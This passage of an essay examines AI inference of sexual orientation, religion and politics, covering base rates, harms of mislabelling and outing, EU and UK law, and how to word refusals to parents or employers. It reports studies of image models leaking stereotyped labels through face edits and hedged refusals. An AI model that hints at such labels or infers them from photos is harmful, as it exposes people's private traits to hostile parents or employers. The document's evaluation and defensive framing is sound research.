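The likelihood ratio determines how much a denial should change the probability that a boy is gay. Suppose 98 percent of straight boys would say no if a parent asked whether they were gay, and half of gay boys would also say no. A denial then lowers the probability from 23 to 13 percent. But if 95 percent of gay boys would be too frightened to say yes, a denial lowers it only to about 22 percent. It is a mistake to treat a denial as a confession, because a denial could raise the probability only if gay boys denied being gay more often than straight boys did. If the son has reason to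 fear the answer, though, his denial may be almost worthless as evidence, which leaves a straight boy with a frightening parent almost no way to show that the inference is wrong.

If an employer secretly searches posts and passes an employee over for promotion because of an inferred label, the employee may never learn about the label or get the chance to correct it.

### A rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the person has the trait, *B* the benefit of acting if they do, and *H* the harm of acting if they don't. Acting is worthwhile only if:

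*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

This rearranges into a minimum probability:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a parent is thinking of telling a son, "I know you're gay." The parent guesses that this would do 10 units of good if he is gay, because he could stop hiding, and 5 units of harm if he is straight, because he would feel watched and misjudged. The minimum probability that would justify speaking is 5/15, or 33 percent. At 23 percent, the expected benefit is 2.3 and the expected harm is about 3.9, so the parent should say nothing. If the flag had an 80 percent chance of being right, the expected benefit would be 8 and the expected harm 1, and the rule would favour speaking.

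The rule also shows when the classifier is useful. With the 90 percent classifier, the probability that a teenager is gay is 23 percent after a flag and 0.4 percent without one. The result can change the decision only for actions whose minimum probability lies between those two figures. Telling a child that the family would love them whoever they turned out to love does almost no harm to a straight child, so a parent can do it without a test. Confronting the son requires a probability of at least 33 percent, so it fails the rule even after a flag. For mammograms, recalling a woman for more imaging falls in the equivalent range because the harm is small and the benefit of finding a cancer is large, but it is hard to think of anything a parent could do that falls in the range here.

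The decision depends on the 10 units of benefit, which are the parent's guess. The son may have been planning to tell his parents next year, or to tell his sister first. If he would rather they didn't know yet, the benefit *B* may be negative. In that case, the left side of the rule is also negative, and no probability is high enough to justify acting.

An employer has even more difficulty naming a benefit to the person labelled. Time off for religious holidays might be one, but the employer can offer that to everyone and let staff ask for it.

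### Harm from wrong labels

The best evidence on wrong labels comes from students whose classmates, rather than software, took them to be gay. *Homophobic Bullying and Suicidal Behavior Among US Heterosexual Youth*, by Parent, Johnson and colleagues, used data from seven states in the 2017 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which asked students whether they had been teased or called names in the past year because someone thought they were gay, lesbian or bisexual. Of 15,234 heterosexual students, 7.1 percent said yes, according to Psychiatric News' *Homophobic Bullying May Increase Suicidal Thoughts in Heterosexual Youth* (2019). Among students who did not identify as heterosexual, 22.9 percent did.

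The base rate matters here too. If three quarters of students were straight, those two percentages would mean nearly half of the students bullied as gay were straight.

After adjusting for bullying in general, Parent and colleagues found that these heterosexual students had 3.4 times the odds of having considered suicide and 3.1 times the odds of having attempted it. When an outcome is common, the ratio of the odds is larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 15 percent of the other heterosexual students had considered suicide, 3.4 times the odds would mean that about 38 percent of these students had, or two and a half times as many. The students answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show that the bullying came first. Unhappy students may attract more bullying, and some who called themselves heterosexual may have been hiding their orientation.

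Other surveys also found that straight students experience homophobic bullying. Rodríguez-Hidalgo and Hurtado-Mellado (2019), in *Prevalence and Psychosocial Predictors of Homophobic Victimization among Adolescents*, surveyed 820 secondary school students and found victims of every orientation, though gay and bisexual students were victimized more often. *Youth bullying because of perceived sexual orientation widespread and damaging* (University of Washington, 2013) reports that in Washington State, bullying over perceived orientation was more strongly linked to depressed mood and suicidal thoughts than bullying for other reasons. None of these studies measures the harm done when a parent privately holds a wrong belief about a child's orientation, which is presumably less than the harm done by a year of name-calling.

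The evidence on adult men is less direct. Borinca, Iacoviello and Valsecchi (2020), in *Men's Discomfort and Anticipated Sexual Misclassification Due to Counter-Stereotypical Behaviors*, asked 192 heterosexual American adults to imagine doing either stereotypically feminine activities, such as taking a ballet class, or stereotypically masculine ones, such as hunting. On a seven-point scale of discomfort, men averaged 4.39 and women 2.99 for the feminine activities. Men and women did not differ significantly for the masculine activities. The paper cites earlier work that traces men's discomfort mainly to expecting others to think they are gay. This suggests that many straight men would dislike being labelled gay, but the study asked about imagined discomfort and did not measure harm.

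A New Jersey police detective lost his rank because his superiors guessed wrong about his politics. According to the US Supreme Court's judgment in *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), colleagues saw Jeffrey Heffernan holding a campaign sign for the mayor's opponent, which he was collecting for his bedridden mother. The next day his superiors demoted him to patrol officer because they thought he supported the campaign. The Court ruled that he could sue even though they were wrong about him. A classifier that treats a picture of someone with a campaign sign as evidence of support could make the same mistake.

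### Harm from correct labels

A correct label can also do harm by revealing something the person had not chosen to share. *Stress of being outed to parents, LGBTQ family support, and depressive symptoms* (McCauley, 2024) analysed a 2017 online survey of 9,272 LGBTQ Americans aged 13 to 17. The parents of 2,795 of them had found out that their child was LGBTQ without the child telling them. Of those teenagers, 69 percent called this extremely stressful and 8 percent said it caused no stress.

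The teenagers whose parents had found out also reported more depressive symptoms than the rest (an average of 1.46 against 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3) and less family support for their identity (2.28 against 2.44 on a scale from 1 to 4). Both differences are small, around a quarter of a standard deviation or less. The comparison group mixed teenagers who had told their parents with others whose parents still didn't know. The survey also can't establish that being found out caused the differences, since teenagers with hostile parents may hide for longer and so be more likely to be found out. The 69 percent figure is stronger evidence because the teenagers were describing the event itself.

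How the family reacts seems to matter more than whether it knows. *Prevalence, severity and risk factors for mental disorders*, an overview of earlier reviews, includes four studies that link rejection by family members to depression and anxiety among young people in sexual minorities. It also includes a study that found no significant relationship between depression and being out to one's family. If a parent would respond well, their knowing might therefore do little harm. A son who hasn't told his parents may have good reasons to expect a worse response, or he may have misjudged them.

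Many schools already use software that monitors what students write and read online. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a brief from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that the search terms may include "gay" and "lesbian". In the center's survey, 29 percent of LGBTQ+ students said that the technology had outed them or someone they knew. The figure among all students was 13 percent, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms of Student Online Activity* (2022).

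The 29 percent includes students who only knew someone who was outed, so the share of LGBTQ+ students who were outed themselves could be much lower. A whole year group can know about one incident. If each student were answering for themselves and ten LGBTQ+ friends, and outings were independent, a rate of about 3 percent per person would produce the 29 percent. The survey was also fairly small, with about 860 high school students according to Government Technology. But even a 3 percent rate would mean many outings in a country where most schools use such software, and CDT's *Off Task* (2023) found that outings were continuing a year later.

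Schools say the software is meant to protect students. In the 2022 survey, 78 percent of teachers said it had flagged students at their school for breaking rules, while 54 percent said the school had used it to refer students to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. Monitoring may also discourage students from seeking help. McCauley cites research in which 44 percent of LGBTQ young people had not told an adult at school about harassment because they feared their parents would find out about their identity.

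Someone can also lose a job because of a correct label. The British armed forces used to discharge gay personnel, and investigators questioned people they suspected of being gay about their private lives. In *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the investigations and discharges of two Royal Air Force members who had admitted being gay violated their right to respect for private life.

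### Where the accuracy argument runs out

The objection that most flags are wrong gets weaker as classifiers improve. It already fails when a classifier is used to identify supporters of a party that half the staff support, so someone with no other objection would have to withdraw it in that case.

Better accuracy can increase the expected harm. Suppose a hostile family would do 10 units of harm to a son correctly flagged as gay and 3 units to a son wrongly flagged. If the flag has a 23 percent chance of being right, the expected harm to a flagged son is 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 3, or about 4.6. If the chance is 95 percent, the expected harm is about 9.7. These numbers are invented, but the expected harm to a flagged person rises with the chance that the flag is right whenever a correct label does more harm than a wrong one.

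A persecutor can easily satisfy the decision rule, because whoever applies it chooses whose benefits and harms count. Someone who sees catching a gay man as a benefit and gives no weight to the suffering of straight men has an *H* of zero, so any probability above zero is high enough. Warning them about false positives achieves nothing. They may want the software mainly as a pretext, in which case its errors don't matter to them.

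Kosinski and Wang think that control over when and to whom people reveal their orientation is crucial to their well-being and safety. But they doubt that laws or technology can reliably protect that control, since people want to show their faces and data crosses borders. They conclude that the safety of gay people depends more on human rights and tolerance than on privacy. They are right that privacy can't be the only protection, but it still matters while tolerance is incomplete, for example to a gay teenager whose family isn't yet tolerant.

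### Objections that don't depend on error rates

People who come out choose when to do it, what to say and who hears first. A parent who uses a classifier to infer their child's sexual orientation from a photograph takes that choice away, even if the result is right and the parent is kind. The loss may be greater for a teenager who hasn't yet decided what to call himself. If the result is interpreted as his identity, it may be a prediction of something that isn't yet true.

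The search also affects everyone it doesn't flag. An employer that checks 5,000 people for a minority religion has examined the private beliefs of all 5,000, including those it correctly doesn't flag. Staff who find out may stop posting about religion or politics, whatever the error rate.

People often guess at each other's sexual orientation or beliefs, and few people would say that a mother wrongs her son by wondering. Wondering leaves him free to speak or stay silent, but if she gathers his photographs and submits them to an AI system, she is deliberately trying to get an answer he hasn't given, and she may leave a record that other people can find.

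### The case for wanting to know

Parents have the stronger claim because they are responsible for their child's safety. A 15-year-old who is being bullied, or is in contact with an adult stranger online, may need help before he is ready to ask for it. If family support protects gay teenagers from depression, finding out early could let a loving parent provide that support sooner.

Many parents want schools to tell them when their child asks to use a different name or pronouns. In CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), a survey of 1,028 parents, 36 percent thought schools should have to do this, and 16 percent thought schools should need the student's permission first. Among the 60 parents who said their own child was LGBTQ+, 48 percent wanted staff to use the requested name with no questions asked, compared with 20 percent of other parents. Because that group was small and the questions were about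 gender rather than orientation, this is only weak evidence that parents with direct experience put more weight on the child's wishes.

A parent's good reasons for wanting to know a child's sexual orientation are mostly about the child's safety. A parent can ask about bullying, watch for signs of depression and make clear that any answer would be welcome. These steps also help a straight child who is in trouble, and a label adds little to them. In an emergency, a classifier's label is a poor starting point because it is probably wrong.

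Employers sometimes have a legitimate interest in what someone believes. A church hiring a minister needs someone who shares its faith, and a party needs a campaign manager who wants it to win. Both can ask openly, and the candidate can decide whether to apply. An employer checking whether it treats religious minorities fairly needs only totals, which it can get from a voluntary, anonymous survey. An employer worried about threats or leaks should investigate what people have done.

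### What the law says

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of biometric systems that categorise individual people to infer their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, among other traits. The ban applies however accurate the system is. It covers inferences from faces and voices, but generally not from likes, names or the content of posts, because those are not biometric data. The Act's duties for users don't apply to someone acting in a purely personal capacity, so the ban affects the employer and companies that supply such systems more than the parent.

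Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions or religious beliefs, or data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes information from which someone could deduce orientation, such as a partner's name (case C-184/20). In 2023 it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct (case C-252/21), so an employer can't avoid it by arguing that its guesses are unreliable. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover a parent who keeps the result at home.

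Employment law can protect people who are labelled wrongly as well as those labelled correctly. In Great Britain, section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 forbids an employer to treat someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic", and sexual orientation and religion or belief are protected. According to the government's explanatory notes, this includes someone wrongly thought to have the characteristic. An employee dismissed because software labelled him gay could therefore bring a claim whether or not he is gay.

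## Answering the person who asks

The parent and the employer may never do these calculations. They will read one reply and decide what it means, so its wording has to account for the mistakes people make with probabilities.

### Why a positive result looks better than it is

The physician David Eddy described the best-known example in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982). He asked doctors to estimate the chance that a woman had breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Her chance before the test was 1 percent, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of women without cancer. About 95 in 100 of the doctors answered around 75 percent. Out of 1,000 women with the same initial risk, 8 with cancer and 99 without would test positive, so the correct answer is about 7.5 percent.

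Eddy's sample was informal, so the 95 is rough. But the doctors' answer is close to the test's sensitivity, which suggests that they mistook sensitivity for positive predictive value. A parent who makes the same mistake with the 90 percent classifier will think a flagged teenager is 90 percent likely to be gay, when the actual probability is 23 percent.

In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer reported that 24 experienced physicians, all working from the same figures for a bowel cancer test, gave answers ranging from 1 to 99 percent for the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease. The correct answer was about 5 percent.

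The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people can neglect a base rate even when there is no test result to consider. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they told one group of participants that some short personality descriptions came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that the pool had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups then estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer. The average estimate was 55 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second. If 50 percent was the right answer for a description in the second group, the right answer for the same description in the first group would have been 84 percent.

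In the 1973 paper "On the Psychology of Prediction", participants read descriptions of men and estimated the chance that each was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the descriptions came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group was told the reverse. One description, of an able and well-liked married man of 30, gave no hint of either profession, and both groups typically said 50 percent. When participants had no description at all, they used the base rate correctly, so a few uninformative details were enough to make them ignore it. A parent who asks an AI about a son's sexual orientation or beliefs knows thousands of details about him, and may ignore the base rate for the same reason.

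In another of their problems, a witness says the taxi in an accident was blue. The witness identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the city's taxis are green and 15 percent are blue. The probability that the taxi was blue is 41 percent, but the typical answer was 80 percent.

People do sometimes use base rates. Kahneman and Tversky changed the taxi problem so that the city had equal numbers of green and blue taxis, but green ones were involved in 85 percent of accidents. The correct answer was still 41 percent, and the typical answer fell to about 60 percent, presumably because the base rate now seemed to reflect how the green taxis' drivers behaved. The base rate for being gay is more like the one in the original problem. Knowing that 3 percent of students are gay gives a parent no reason why their son would or wouldn't be, so the parent can easily dismiss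 the figure as being about other people's children.

People also use base rates more when they see that a case was drawn at random. When Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank (1988) let participants draw the engineer and lawyer descriptions from an urn themselves, the participants' estimates moved closer to the correct ones. Jonathan Koehler concluded in his review *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) that people seldom ignore base rates completely, and that how much they use them depends on the task. But a parent asking about a son, or a manager asking about an employee they already distrust, doesn't think of that person as a random draw.

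### Counts of people instead of percentages

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes a long dispute about these errors. Kahneman and Tversky's followers treat them as evidence of built-in biases, while Gigerenzer's followers blame the form in which experimenters present the numbers.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested a different form, *natural frequencies*. These are counts of people that preserve the size of each group. The same classifier can be described in two ways:

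- **In percentages:** 3.2 percent of students are gay. The classifier flags 90 percent of gay students and 10 percent of the others.
- **In counts:** Of 1,000 students, 32 are gay. The classifier flags 29 of those 32 and 97 of the other 968.

Counts already include the base rate, so a reader only has to add 29 and 97 and see what share of the 126 is gay. With percentages, the reader has to multiply, add and then divide.

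In many studies, people have solved Bayesian problems more accurately with counts than with percentages, though the size of the improvement varies widely. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, gives Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's original result. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports the averages from a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs. Three other studies tested particular groups: *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, and *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, which tested students.

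| Study | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | 22% | 48% |
| McDowell and Jacobs (meta-analysis) | 4% | 24% |
| *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* | 20% | 39% |
| *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* | 0–2% | 37–40% |
| *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* | 36% | 68% |

In *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a Cochrane review of 35 studies, people understood information better when given counts instead of percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given counts would score higher than about three quarters of those given percentages.

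But even with counts, 76 percent of participants in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong. In the three studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, all of which used counts, only 14 to 17 percent answered correctly. The paper argues that researchers have often overestimated how much counts help the general population. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

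Weber and colleagues found that many participants given counts converted them back into probabilities and then went wrong in the harder calculation. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) reports a trial with 329 medical and psychology students. The most common error with counts was to give the test's sensitivity as the answer, the same mistake that Eddy's doctors seem to have made. Still, 36 percent of students answered correctly with counts, compared with 22 percent with odds and likelihood ratios. Odds are a poor choice for a reply to a stranger, though they are convenient for someone who knows the method.

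The students also rated the same test as less accurate when they saw it described in counts. Using counts could therefore help with a parent inclined to trust a classifier too much.

These experiments asked people to work out the answer, but a reply can state it. Someone who reads "Of 126 students flagged, 29 are gay" has nothing to calculate, so the failure rates above probably overstate how often a reader would misunderstand it. It is less clear whether the sentence would change what the reader does, because Cochrane found no comparison that measured behaviour. A parent could understand the sentence and still assume that their son was one of the 29, just as Kahneman and Tversky's participants knew how many engineers there were and barely used the number.

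### How current systems respond

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested two image models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, on AI-generated faces to avoid making claims about real people. Both models consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight when shown 150 of the faces one at a time, typically replying that appearance can't reveal sexual orientation. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92 percent of the time and GPT 91 percent.

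The models complied much more often when asked to change a face. The researchers asked each model to make 1,002 faces look gay or straight and like members of one of four racial or ethnic groups, for a total of 8,016 requests. GPT refused about 24 percent even after five tries, and Gemini refused only five requests. Because every request also named a race or ethnicity, these rates don't isolate the effect of sexual orientation. But GPT refused requests containing "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and it sometimes refused a request that it accepted on another try.

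The edited faces followed stereotypes closely enough for a separate classifier to tell the "gay" ones from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88 percent accuracy. This isn't evidence about real gay people, because the faces are synthetic. When the researchers asked the models to invent a character from each edited picture, without mentioning the edit, the models gave the "gay" versions jobs in fashion and theatre more often. A system that refuses to label a boy could therefore still hint at a label when describing him.

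Even a refusal can contain a hint. Datta and colleagues give an example that says a photograph can't show orientation but adds that one of the two images "exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community", which is the part a parent would remember.

An AI can also overstate its case when it refuses. It is fair to say that orientation can't be determined from a photograph if "determine" means "establish", but a parent may take this to mean that photographs contain no information about orientation. Dating photographs do contain some, and a parent who finds Wang and Kosinski's study may conclude that the AI was hiding the truth.

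The main experiments ran from December 2025 to January 2026, so newer models may respond differently. The researchers informally repeated some of the editing requests as late as August 2026 and got similar results, but they don't report repeating the questions about who was gay.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to classify individuals by their behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test in which the model was supposed to refuse questions about a speaker that a voice recording can't settle, such as their religious beliefs or sexual preference, and to hedge its answers about traits such as accent. The model responded correctly 84 percent of the time, up from 60 percent for an early version. That figure combines refusals with hedged answers, so it doesn't show how often the model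 guessed someone's orientation.

Having a system answer only when its confidence is high is not enough to make it refuse when it should, as Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) show in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*. They studied a model that highlights whatever part of a picture matches a phrase. It had no way to decline, so when someone typed "the criminal" it had to highlight somebody. Confidence signals could identify requests for objects that weren't in the picture, such as a pizza, but worked much less well for "the criminal" or "the Muslim". The researchers argue that a model should not answer requests like these last two, however confident it is.

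After being trained to decline, the model refused 99.8 percent of the sensitive words it had seen in training but only 62 percent of new ones. A system that has learned to refuse "Is he gay?" may therefore not refuse "Has she stopped believing?", so developers need to test many wordings and many traits.

### Three possible answers

An AI system could give the parent a guess with a caveat, such as "He may be gay, but guesses like this are often wrong." This is the only one of the three options that answers the question, and it trusts the parent to handle uncertainty. It might also keep the parent from turning to a worse tool that gives no warning. But the parent would have to discount the guess correctly, which most people in the experiments could not do even when given all the figures. And if the guess is right, the caveat does nothing to protect a son who wasn't ready to tell his parents.

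An honest guess would also be nearly useless, because it would be "probably not" for almost every child. A frightened or hostile parent might take that as reassurance, and any other answer would stand out.

A bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that," discloses nothing and contains no figures to misread. It is also the easiest response to test, because a developer can check that the words stay the same. But it leaves the parent believing that another tool could supply the answer, and some parents will take it as a tactful yes. It also does nothing to help a son who is being bullied.

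A refusal can itself be evidence that someone is gay if the system refuses only for some people. Suppose it tells parents "he seems straight" when a boy fits the stereotype and refuses otherwise, so that it refuses for 90 percent of gay boys and 30 percent of straight boys. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that a boy is gay from 3.2 to 9 percent. To avoid this, the system must be equally likely to refuse whatever the person looks like or has posted, and it must treat "Is he straight?" the same way as "Is he gay?" It can still report what people have openly said about themselves, because that requires no inference.

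The third option is to refuse, briefly explain how often such tools are wrong, and offer to help with whatever is worrying the parent. The explanation is still useful if the parent has already tried another tool or tries one later. The offer may help the parent more than a correct label would.

If the only reason for refusing is that 97 of 126 flags are wrong, the parent can reasonably ask for a better test. A reply should therefore begin by explaining that the information belongs to the person it describes, a reason that would hold even if the test were perfect. The error rate can follow as a warning about other tools.

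A parent may also read "29 of 126" as a 23 percent chance that their own son is gay, even though nothing has flagged him. Whoever replies has to make clear that the figures describe a hypothetical tool and a group of strangers. They should also keep the reply short, because a parent who asked one question may resent a lecture on statistics, and ask whether the parent is worried instead of assuming so.

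The third answer looks best for the parent, but this is a judgement, since the experiments on counts tested people's arithmetic, not what worried people do next. The explanation for the employer can be even shorter, because detailed error rates might only encourage the employer to buy a more accurate system, and they would weaken the refusal whenever the belief in question was common.

### Two replies

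A reply to a parent who uploads photographs of a 15-year-old and asks whether he is gay could read:

> I won't guess whether your son is gay, from photographs or anything else. That's for him to tell you if and when he wants to, and I'd say the same about anyone's child. I'd be wary of any tool that does offer an answer. If a tool were right about nine in ten gay students and nine in ten of the rest, it would label about 126 of 1,000 typical American high school students as gay, and about 97 of those 126 wouldn't be. Those figures describe the tool's accuracy and aren't evidence about your son. Has something happened that made you wonder? If he seems unhappy, or someone is giving him a hard time, you can ask him about that without asking about his orientation, and I can help you think of how to start. If you're worried that he might hurt himself, it's important to contact a crisis line or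 a doctor now.

The count depends on the question. Far more than 3 percent of teenagers disagree with a parent about religion, so a parent who asks whether a daughter has lost her faith should get different figures. If there is no good base rate for the claim, the reply can leave the count out.

A reply to an employer who asks which members of staff belong to a particular religion or support a particular party could read:

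> I won't infer your employees' religion or politics from their names, photographs or posts, whether you ask about one person or all of them. It's up to them whether to share that, and a more accurate tool wouldn't change my answer. Some of the labels would also be wrong, and you'd have no good way of telling which. Acting on a label could break the law whether it was right or wrong. What do you need to decide? For holiday cover, you could invite everyone to request the dates that matter to them. To check whether people are treated fairly, you could run a voluntary, anonymous survey. If you're concerned about a threat, a leak or someone's conduct, you can tell me what happened and I can help you plan a fair investigation that leaves beliefs out of it.

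Either requester may push back with "Just give me a percentage" or "I won't hold you to it." The system should refuse in the same way, because a percentage is still a guess. If it gave in for some people and not others, the difference could itself become a clue.
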